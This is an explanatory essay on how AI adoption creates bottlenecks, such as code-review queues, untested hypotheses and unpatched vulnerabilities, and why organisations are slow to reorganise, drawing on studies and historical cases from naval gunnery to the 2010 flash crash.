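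This is the upward part of the J, but the average firm's gain of 0.3% in sales per worker recovers only a fraction of the earlier productivity loss of about 2%, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The calculation also leaves out firms that failed, which makes the growth look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues say they cannot tell when adopters come out ahead. They also find that plants without AI were more productive if other plants in the same firm used it. The plant figures miss this benefit, so a company may recover sooner than the plant where it first tried AI.

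Studies of other firms leave it unclear how much AI itself contributes. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reviews several of them. In the United States, firms that hired people with AI skills grew faster, though this was mostly true of larger firms. In France, firms that used AI were more productive largely because productive firms were more likely to adopt it, except among firms that had developed AI in-house.

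### Teaching 515 startups where to use AI

A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides which firms get help. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 startups in an online training programme. It tested whether firms gain little from AI because they do not know where in their work to use it, which the paper calls the mapping problem.

In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen reports that every startup had the same tools and received three hours of technical training a week and about $25,000 worth of credits. The two groups differed mainly in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. In one group, 255 firms studied how other companies had reorganised around AI, while the other 260 firms learned ordinary startup methods, such as how to test an idea on customers.

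One of the cases was FazeShift, a company that collects payments for businesses. In the usual eight-step process, a clerk moves figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website, then writes to the customer. FazeShift automated all eight steps, whereas most people would first think of having AI draft the emails. People handle only the cases that the software flags.

Studying such cases for an hour a week led firms to find 44% more uses for AI, 8.8 on average against 6.1 in a group with the same software and technical training. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the other group's revenue. They said they needed 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change.

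Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a few big successes did much to raise the average. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides points to a chart in the paper in which slightly fewer of the firms taught about AI had any revenue, 46.6% against 48.1% of the others. The sums could also be small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

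The trial's registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), listed three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm still existed six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The programme began in September 2025 and the paper came out the following March, too early to report on survival. The trial also did not measure the quality of the work, as thinkingaides notes. One startup had AI plan clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans, and a mistake there could take much longer than ten weeks to surface. The increase in AI uses is therefore the firmest result, and the doubling of revenue is encouraging but fragile.

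The trial is weaker evidence about large, old organisations, because the median startup had four people. Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, notes that founders of such a firm can reorganise over a weekend. Like the newcomer who has to build a factory anyway, they have no old plant to write off, no whiteboard system to damage, and few colleagues who might resist. The results of McElheran and colleagues suggest that following the same advice would cost an old manufacturer much more.

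Some of the lesson should still apply. In the 2021 factory survey, 28% of plant managers said that a lack of applications for AI had prevented or delayed their use of it, and examples from similar plants might help them. But 43% named cost, and a workshop does not make reorganisation cheaper. A fair test would be to give the same case studies to some divisions of a large company and follow them for several years.

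### Working alone and working together at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, comes closer to the conditions of an established firm. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports how 791 of its professionals spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's product development usually requires.

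People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. AI also gave them some of what a teammate would have contributed. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI.

These results suggest that some shared work has become optional. If one person with AI can write the first draft of a product idea, the company may not need a meeting between two departments to produce it. But in the experiment, the organisers decided who worked alone. In an ordinary week, an employee with a chatbot is still invited to the same meetings, much as the mill at Taftville used its new motor to run the old shafts. Someone with the authority to cancel those meetings has to do so, and a one-day experiment cannot show whether they would.

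Dropping the meetings could also be a mistake. AI improved people's ideas but not their ability to pick the best ones, so the company still needs people to judge the proposals. Simply adding AI to an existing team is also risky. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which trust and coordination suffered once AI joined the teams, so they performed worse overall even though the AI was better than people at a particular task.

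## Why speeding up one step of a process creates a queue at the next

If staff at a company like Procter & Gamble use AI to write twice as many product proposals, the managers who choose among them may become the bottleneck. A bottleneck is the slowest step in a process, and it limits the output of the whole.

### The speed-up formula and the queue

Suppose that a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

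1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The steps that don't speed up limit how much faster a whole process can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40% of the time spent on a program and AI does it ten times faster, the writing falls to 4% of the original total while the other work still takes 60%. The job now takes 64% of the original time, so it is only 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast.

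The formula leaves out waiting time. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, taking longer on some than others. If the reviewer can handle *m* items per day and *a* items arrive per day, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(*m* − *a*) days.

If a reviewer can handle 10 items a day and 8 arrive daily, each item takes half a day on average from arrival to completion. If 9.8 arrive, each takes 5 days, so 22.5% more work makes the delay ten times as long. The reviewer has almost no slack to catch up after a busy morning, and the average number of items in hand rises from four to 49. Above 10 a day, the backlog grows without limit. If 12 arrive, it grows by two a day, or about 500 in a working year.

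An organisation in this position can add reviewers, spend less time on each item, let some items skip review or ask the authors to slow down.

### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

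The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted it with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the comparison does not show how much of it AI caused.

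Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

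For a while, the delays followed the same course as in the queueing model. The 90th-percentile completion time for the company's merged changes rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review. For changes that received a commented review, the figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

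The lighter review did not visibly reduce quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but it should have risen if many serious faults had got through. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those faults, or perhaps much of the old reviewing had caught few. But developers only undo a change when they notice a problem, so this measure misses code that will be hard to maintain or fail a year later.

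The company was also unusually keen on AI, set no limit on spending for the tools, and let developers choose when to start using them. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound on what other firms can expect.

Human review has held up better in some other places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source AI projects. A second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and this share did not fall as AI spread. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. Among contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

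### From written code to software that people use

A merged change is still some way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have spoiled the comparison.

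The table shows the effects of two kinds of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and a supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version of the software that the developer publishes for others to use.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
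| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Some developers also used autonomous agents, which work alone until a task is done. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by as much as 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50% and releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues model how a gain at one stage carries over to the next if people put no more effort into the later stage:

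gain = (p·s^r + (1 − p))^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here s is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown. If that output rises by 1%, the next stage's output rises by p%. σ measures how easily more input can replace human effort. At σ = 0.5, the expression matches the speed-up formula above. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are p = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.59, compared with 4 at σ = 0.5. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, so these values are only suggestive, but they imply that additional code adds little unless people have time to work on it.

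The gains shrink from stage to stage, which suggests that human work such as review holds back releases, but the study did not observe how carefully anyone reviewed the code. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a version with ten new features counts the same as a version with one, so the true gain may be more than 30%. The data come from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

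Demirer and colleagues had only indirect evidence of quality, from app stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor. Or they may be as good as earlier ones, but people have no more time to try them. In that case, faster code review would not help.

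### Untested hypotheses in science

Scientists can now produce ideas and analyses faster, but many still have to test them in a laboratory. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

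We would expect this if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or its subsidiary Google DeepMind, so they have a reason to stress the hours saved, but little reason to invent a bottleneck. However, the survey relied on researchers' impressions rather than a count of hypotheses.

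A laboratory that can run only ten experiments may learn more by choosing the best ten of 50 hypotheses than by testing the only ten it has. This works only if its scientists can tell which hypotheses are best, and the people at Procter & Gamble got no better at picking the best ideas with AI. Survey respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions, so some laboratories may be choosing poorly from their longer lists.

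Checking AI's work takes time too. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the hours AI saves them checking its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that users followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests.

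People in a hurry may not check the AI's output at all. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that did a short research project with AI assistants. They logged 33 exchanges with the AI, accepted one result, modified five, and recorded no decision on the other 27. All three teams complained that they had more material than they could take in. The sample is tiny, and some participants may have made decisions without writing them down.

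### Software flaws that wait for a repair

An unpatched security flaw does more harm than an untested hypothesis, because an attacker may also find it. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers for repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results for these projects up to 22 May.

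| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If the unchecked findings prove real as often as the checked ones, the model had found about 3,900 serious flaws, roughly 50 for every one that maintainers had patched. Most of the queue had not reached the maintainers. Some 4,450 findings were still unchecked, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

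The comparison makes maintainers look slower than they were. By convention, they have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and much of that period remained. Some had also fixed flaws without announcing it. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which leaves out those that have gone unpatched longest.

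The security specialist Bruce Schneier distrusts the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. If many of the flaws were less serious than Anthropic thinks, maintainers would have good reason to leave them for later, and the low number of patches would be weak evidence that they lack capacity. Outside firms did most of the checking and found that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, though only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. These results answer part of his objection, but others cannot repeat the checks until Anthropic publishes more.

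Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws, not all of them necessarily serious, in its first three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These organisations employ people to fix their software and need not wait for a stranger's report. A volunteer has to read the report, judge whether it is genuine and write the patch, often after a day's work elsewhere.

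Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Others preferred to receive the findings unchecked, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 flaws of all severities this way. Anthropic also enlisted six security firms to reproduce the flaws and reassess their severity, and partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patched software into use.

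Public institutions were under strain even before Mythos. The US National Vulnerability Database catalogues known flaws and adds details that other organisations use to decide what to patch first. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the database now adds those details only for the highest-risk flaws. Like the software company, it has kept up by giving most items less attention.

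### Can AI do the reviewing as well?

There is a good argument that the queues will be temporary. If AI can write code, it can also review it, and investment brings the largest return at the step that holds up everything else. Suppose review is another 20% of the work on a program, and AI makes it ten times faster as well. The whole job is then 2.17 times as fast as it was originally, instead of 1.56 times.

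*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and interviews suggest that some adopted it because of a growing workload. Far fewer, between 13% and 23%, let AI write review comments on its own. Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck moving towards the end of the process as newer tools take over more stages, and think the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

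Mathematics and theoretical computer science have gone furthest in automating the checking of results. Researchers there can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this with removing a critical bottleneck, and argues that other sciences will speed up to the extent that they can automate their own checks. In most of them, no program can settle whether a result is right. A new drug still has to be tested in patients, though AI may find suitable patients for a trial sooner.

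Code review lies between these cases. Automated tests catch some faults, but deciding whether a change is wise or will be easy to maintain takes judgement. Researchers have only begun to measure how well AI reviewers find faults, and a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make when writing code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rate at which changes were later undone held steady. This is encouraging, but the data cover less than a year of mostly automated review.

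Even a successful investment may not shorten the queue for long. At that company, the number of pull requests tripled in little more than a year. If growth continued at that pace, doubling the reviewers' capacity would offset only about eight months of growth. To keep the queue short, a firm would have to keep expanding review as fast as AI expands output, or accept that people look at a smaller share of the work each year. The staff who review safety tests at AI developers face the same choice.

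Investment also goes to bottlenecks that cost someone money. A software company pays for AI review because late releases hurt its sales. Volunteer maintainers earn nothing from a faster patch, and a public database has no customers to charge, so both depend on donors or governments to notice the queue and pay to shorten it. Science is partly in the same position, because journal reviewers are usually unpaid, and a journal that receives twice as many papers cannot simply buy twice as much of their time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new ways to sustain peer review, and describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

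## Why organisations keep old routines, and how accidents force new ones

The queues behind AI-assisted work get shorter only if someone notices them and reorganises the work. Organisations often fail to do this even when the problem is plain and the remedy is cheap. Much of what they do follows routines, which are ways of doing a task that an organisation repeats without deciding on them each time. A hospital or a navy could not function without routines, but routines tend to outlast the conditions that produced them.

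### Why reliable organisations are hard to change

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained resistance to change as a by-product of qualities that people want in an organisation. Customers, courts and funders prefer organisations that perform consistently and can account for how they reached a result. A hospital, for example, has to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment, which it can do only if it works in much the same way from month to month. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) summary of the theory, standardised routines and formal goals keep an organisation's structure stable and therefore hard to change, and attempts to change its core make failure more likely. Inertia also increases with age and size.

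The theory holds even if managers are sensible. If reliable organisations survive more often than unreliable ones, most survivors will be organisations that find change difficult. A hospital that rearranged its radiology department for every new version of its scan-reading software might well be a worse hospital.

Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that old and large organisations will be slow to change, but not which changes they will miss. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers an answer by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together, which it calls architectural knowledge. Firms often cope well with a better part, but have far more trouble when the parts stay much the same and fit together differently.

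Their main example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. One group designs the motors and another the blades, and the two meet weekly because their work affects each other. The people who design the controls have learned to ask about the motor's power and ignore what it is made of. Anyone who wants a quieter fan starts with the motor and its housing. These habits contain most of what the firm knows about how a fan fits together, and nobody has needed to think about them for years. A small portable fan has the same main parts, but they affect each other differently. If the firm starts making one, the motor and blade designers will go on meeting every week, and may discover only after several failures that they have been discussing the wrong things.

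In the 1970s, a carmaker's engineers used their usual method to design a bonnet from a new steel that was stronger and could be thinner. In tests, the engine's vibrations made the bonnet shake. The method had always worked with the old steel, although no one knew quite why. Xerox, which had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, took almost eight years to respond to rivals' smaller machines and lost half its market share in that time.

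Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected data on every product developed between 1962 and 1986. The way the parts fitted together changed four times, and each time a newcomer took the lead. However, Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several such examples, so their results cannot show how often established firms fail in general.

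AI can easily look like a better part for an existing process. A software company may use a model to write code faster and change nothing else. But code review has long relied on the person submitting a change having written it line by line and being able to explain it, a connection few companies wrote down. AI removes that connection without changing the organisation chart.

### The US Navy and continuous-aim firing

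In "Gunfire at Sea", the historian Elting Morison (1950) describes how the US Navy turned down a method that made its guns many times more accurate. Naval guns were hard to aim because ships roll. A gunner estimated the distance to the target, set the barrel at a fixed angle, and waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. To allow for his reaction time, he had to decide to fire slightly before the sights lined up, and each gunner learned how early through long practice. Telescopic sights existed, but they were fixed to the barrel, so the recoil drove them into the gunner's eye.

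In 1898, Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser *Scylla*, watched his crews practise in rough weather and saw that one gunner shot much better than the rest. He was unconsciously turning the wheel that raised and lowered his gun, partly cancelling the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do this easily, mounted the telescope on a sleeve that stayed still while the barrel recoiled, and rigged up a small moving target for daily practice. Gunners could now keep their sights on the target throughout the roll. Every part was already on board, so this was an architectural change in Henderson and Clark's sense.

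Morison puts the resulting gain in accuracy at about 3,000 per cent in six years. In 1899, five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old hulk 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total, both times in the sails. Six years later, one gunner made 15 hits in a minute at the same distance, on a target 75 feet by 25. Comparing these two results overstates the improvement, because one is a single gunner's excellent minute and the other is the ordinary shooting of five ships. But the old standard was certainly poor. In the war with Spain in 1898, the US Navy fired 9,500 shots at close range and only 121 of them, or 1.3 per cent, hit.

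William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900, tried it on his own ship, and sent 13 long reports to Washington over two years. At first nobody replied. Officials filed the reports, and cockroaches ate parts of some of them. When Sims sent copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, answered that American equipment was as good as British equipment, that any fault must lie with the crews, and that continuous aim was impossible. In the bureau's experiments, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to cancel a ship's roll. But the bureau had run the experiments on dry land, where the gunners had to shift the whole weight of the gun. At sea, a heavy gun tends to stay where it is while the ship moves around it, so the gunners need less force. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

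Sims then wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years. Sims was better known than the legend of an unknown junior officer suggests. According to War on the Rocks, Roosevelt had read and valued Sims's reports from Paris in 1897 and 1898, when Sims was naval attaché there and Roosevelt was Assistant Secretary of the Navy.

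Morison gives several reasons for the refusal. Sims was a lieutenant 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment that the men reading his reports had designed, and the Navy had just won a war with its old methods. Morison thinks the main reason was that the Navy was a society as well as a fighting force, and its members sensed that new gunnery would rearrange that society. Gunnery officers, whom nobody had taken very seriously, did become some of the most important men on board, and the promotion lists soon reflected this.

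Sims also made it harder for his opponents to give in. He wrote to a friend that he wanted "scalps or nothing", and after his attacks an official could hardly accept the reform without looking weak or wrong. Morison nevertheless concludes that no military service can reform itself, and wonders if the same is true of every society. His account relies a good deal on Sims's own letters.

One case cannot support such a broad conclusion, and this one partly contradicts it. Scott, as an insider, reformed his own ships within about a year because a captain could change the gears and the training without permission. Sims needed the consent of two bureaus that had reasons to refuse. He was therefore held back less by being an insider than by needing approval from the people who had created the routine.

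Morison's other example, from the steel industry, suggests that organisations can also get around the problem by training people who are new to the work. Of ten American companies that took up the Bessemer process between 1864 and 1871, nine brought in experienced British workers and did better at first. The tenth, Cambria, trained Pennsylvania farm boys. The process kept changing, the British workers resented every change, and by the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead.

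### Coal machinery and the teams it broke up

In British coal mines, by contrast, managers embraced the new machinery but gave too little thought to the teams that would use it. Before mechanisation, small groups of men dug coal by hand from short faces and took responsibility for the whole job. Machines let mines work a single long face, and managers divided the work into specialised tasks spread over three shifts. One group cut under the coal, another shovelled it on to a conveyor, and a third moved the conveyor forward for the next day.

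Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* introduces the classic account of this change, a 1951 article by the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth. They described how the new method broke up the working groups of the men it was supposed to benefit. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that productivity did not rise in step with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories, and those who stayed missed about 20% of their shifts. Supervisors, who now had to do all the coordinating, had become coercive.

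Bamforth had found an exception in the pit where he used to work. Better roof control had made it possible to mine a new seam, the Haighmoor, with shorter faces. The men there went back to working in the old kind of team, but with modern equipment. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the miners, backed by their union, had proposed how to staff it.

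In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two long coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits with the same cutting machinery. On one, 38 men belonged to 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed one team, rotated between tasks and shared their pay equally.

| | 14 separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of what the face could yield | 78% | 95% |
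| Shifts missed | 20% | 8.2% |
| Daily cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Working time spent on extra tasks | 32% | under 1% |

The extra tasks explain much of the difference. The men who cut the coal earned money by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some for the shovellers to dig out. The shovellers earned theirs by the ton and took little care over where they put the roof supports, which the next shift had to move. Extra tasks took up 32% of the time, and 25 of those 32 percentage points were work that one group had made for another. The mine paid for that work too, so nobody objected.

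The managers had not seen this. They described the divided face as very normal and well established, and when the researchers showed them the results, they first tried to explain the face away as a special case. Over the years they had come to see its performance as natural. Introducing the single team took a year of negotiations, which might have failed without support from senior management. Some supervisors felt their jobs had vanished, and one of the three officials in charge of shifts was indeed no longer needed.

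Trist and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one face of each kind, and that the best divided faces probably did better than the worst unified ones. The single team also had a bonus that depended on everyone's output, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the organisation from that of the pay. In a second comparison, two neighbouring teams had the same pay agreement, but the men in one mostly kept to a single task. The fully rotating team extracted only 2 or 3 percentage points more of the available coal. Most of the larger gap between the unified and divided faces therefore probably came from shared pay and joint responsibility for the whole cycle, which both of these teams had.

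The divided system lasted for decades because its problems occurred every day and seemed normal. No accident was needed to show that the system worked badly, and none forced the change.

### A railway collision and exploding boilers

Accidents are useful warnings because nobody mistakes them for normal operation. The Western Railroad of Massachusetts opened its first section in 1839, and by the end of 1841 it ran more than 150 miles from Worcester to Albany. It had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions had to wait for each other at passing places, and there was no telegraph to warn a crew that the other train was late. On shorter railways, one superintendent could oversee everything. The Western had grown too long for that, but it had not adopted another system. On 5 October 1841, two of its passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring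 17 other people.

The Massachusetts legislature began an inquiry, and within eight weeks the company had a plan to reorganise. The railway divided its line into sections and put named managers in charge of trains, track and repairs in each one. These managers answered to headquarters in Springfield. Conductors received fixed timetables and detailed instructions for delays and breakdowns. The business historian Alfred Chandler, who describes the reorganisation in *The Visible Hand* (1977), regards the result as the first modern management structure in an American business.

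The collision explains why the structure appeared when it did, but it was not the only reason for having one. Other long railways adopted and extended similar arrangements in the 1850s, largely because their running costs were higher than those of short lines and their managers could not tell why. Daniel McCallum, who ran the Erie Railroad, argued that a superintendent could attend personally to 50 miles of line but needed a system for 500. Without the collision, the Western would probably have concluded some years later that it needed a system too.

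The remedy for steamboat explosions came more slowly. A boiler explosion on the *Washington* in 1816 was among the first to kill people on an American river steamboat. Many more followed as owners used high-pressure engines and crews raced each other. Steamboats lacked regular inspections, a safe limit on pressure, and proof that their engineers knew the job. Congress passed a first law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed well over 100 people. By the end of 1848, the US Patent Office had counted 233 explosions, which had killed more than 2,500 people. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, 36 years after the *Washington* explosion.

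Ignorance explains part of the delay. Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded, and some believed that overheated water gave off an explosive gas. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and historians often call this its first research grant. The institute burst boilers on purpose, disproved the gas theory, and in 1836 published its findings with a draft law. For the remaining 16 years of the delay, Congress knew much of what it needed to know. John G. Burke's 1966 history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, attributes those years largely to doubts about whether the federal government should interfere with private property, and to the belief that owners would take care of their boats out of self-interest.

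The 1838 steamboat law required inspections but set no standard for them. An inspector only had to certify that a boiler was sound, and the boat's owner paid his fee. The 1852 law set a maximum pressure, required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and created a federal service to license engineers and pilots. Deaths on passenger steamboats then fell considerably, but the law did not cover every vessel, and it did not prevent the *Sultana* explosion of 1865, which killed more than 1,100 people.

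The Western changed the way it worked eight weeks after its collision, while steamboats changed only after more than 233 explosions. The railway could act sooner because its directors owned both trains and could write new rules for their own staff, and legislators were watching them. Steamboats belonged to hundreds of owners, and only Congress could bind them all. Each explosion ruined one owner and left the others free to blame a careless engineer. The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference, since the railway collision killed two people.

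### Automated trading

Financial markets repeated both patterns within three years. By 2010, computers carried out most trades in American shares, many of them in fractions of a second. Exchanges had rules, introduced after the crash of 1987, for halting the whole market after a very large fall, but no common rule for pausing trading in a single share whose price had become implausible.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. That September, the two federal agencies that regulate shares and futures published a joint report tracing the fall to a mutual fund that was using a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set only to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders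 bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, although a sale of similar size had once taken more than five hours. More than 20,000 trades in some 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some at a cent or $100,000.

The futures market steadied after an automatic pause of five seconds. By 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had approved trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2013, exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands that block trades at prices outside them.

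The SEC acted before people had agreed on the cause, which is still in dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. The pauses were still a reasonable remedy because they limit the damage from a sudden fall, whatever its cause. But they also created problems. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts, and traders struggled to value funds whose shares had stopped trading.

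Knight Capital, one of the largest American stockbrokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and sent orders without counting how many had already gone through. To stop the orders, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made all eight run the old function. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

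Knight lacked two simple safeguards: a written rule that a second technician must check an installation, and a control that cut off trading when losses passed a limit. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated such messages as alarms.

Knight's case does not fit the pattern in which accidents lead to rules and rules lead to safety. The SEC had required brokers to have controls against faulty orders since July 2011, a year before the loss, and had proposed that requirement in January 2010, before the flash crash. Knight had policies in writing but lacked the controls that mattered. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, and in November 2014 adopted stricter requirements for testing and backing up trading systems. These cover exchanges and other central parts of the market, but not ordinary brokers like Knight.

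### Recombinant DNA and preparation before an accident

People remember exploding boilers and forget machines that came into use without trouble, so a list of famous failures will always suggest that organisations learn only from disaster. Testing that idea requires cases in which precautions came before any disaster, and the usual example is recombinant DNA.

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from two different viruses. One of them could cause tumours in animals, and Berg had planned to put its DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of work. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide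 how that work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines.

| Technology | Missing practice | What brought the change | Time from technology to practice |
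|---|---|---|---|
| Naval guns with telescopic sights | Continuous aim | The president's intervention | 4 years from Scott's method, 10 from the first sight |
| Coal-face machinery | Teams responsible for the whole cycle | Miners and a local manager, in a new seam | Decades |
| Long single-track railway | Chain of command and timetable rules | A collision that killed two | 2 years |
| Steamboat boilers | Inspection, pressure limits, licensed engineers | Hundreds of explosions | 22 years from the first deaths to a weak law, 36 to an effective one |
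| High-speed share trading | Pauses for single shares | The flash crash | About 5 years, the last 5 weeks after the crash |
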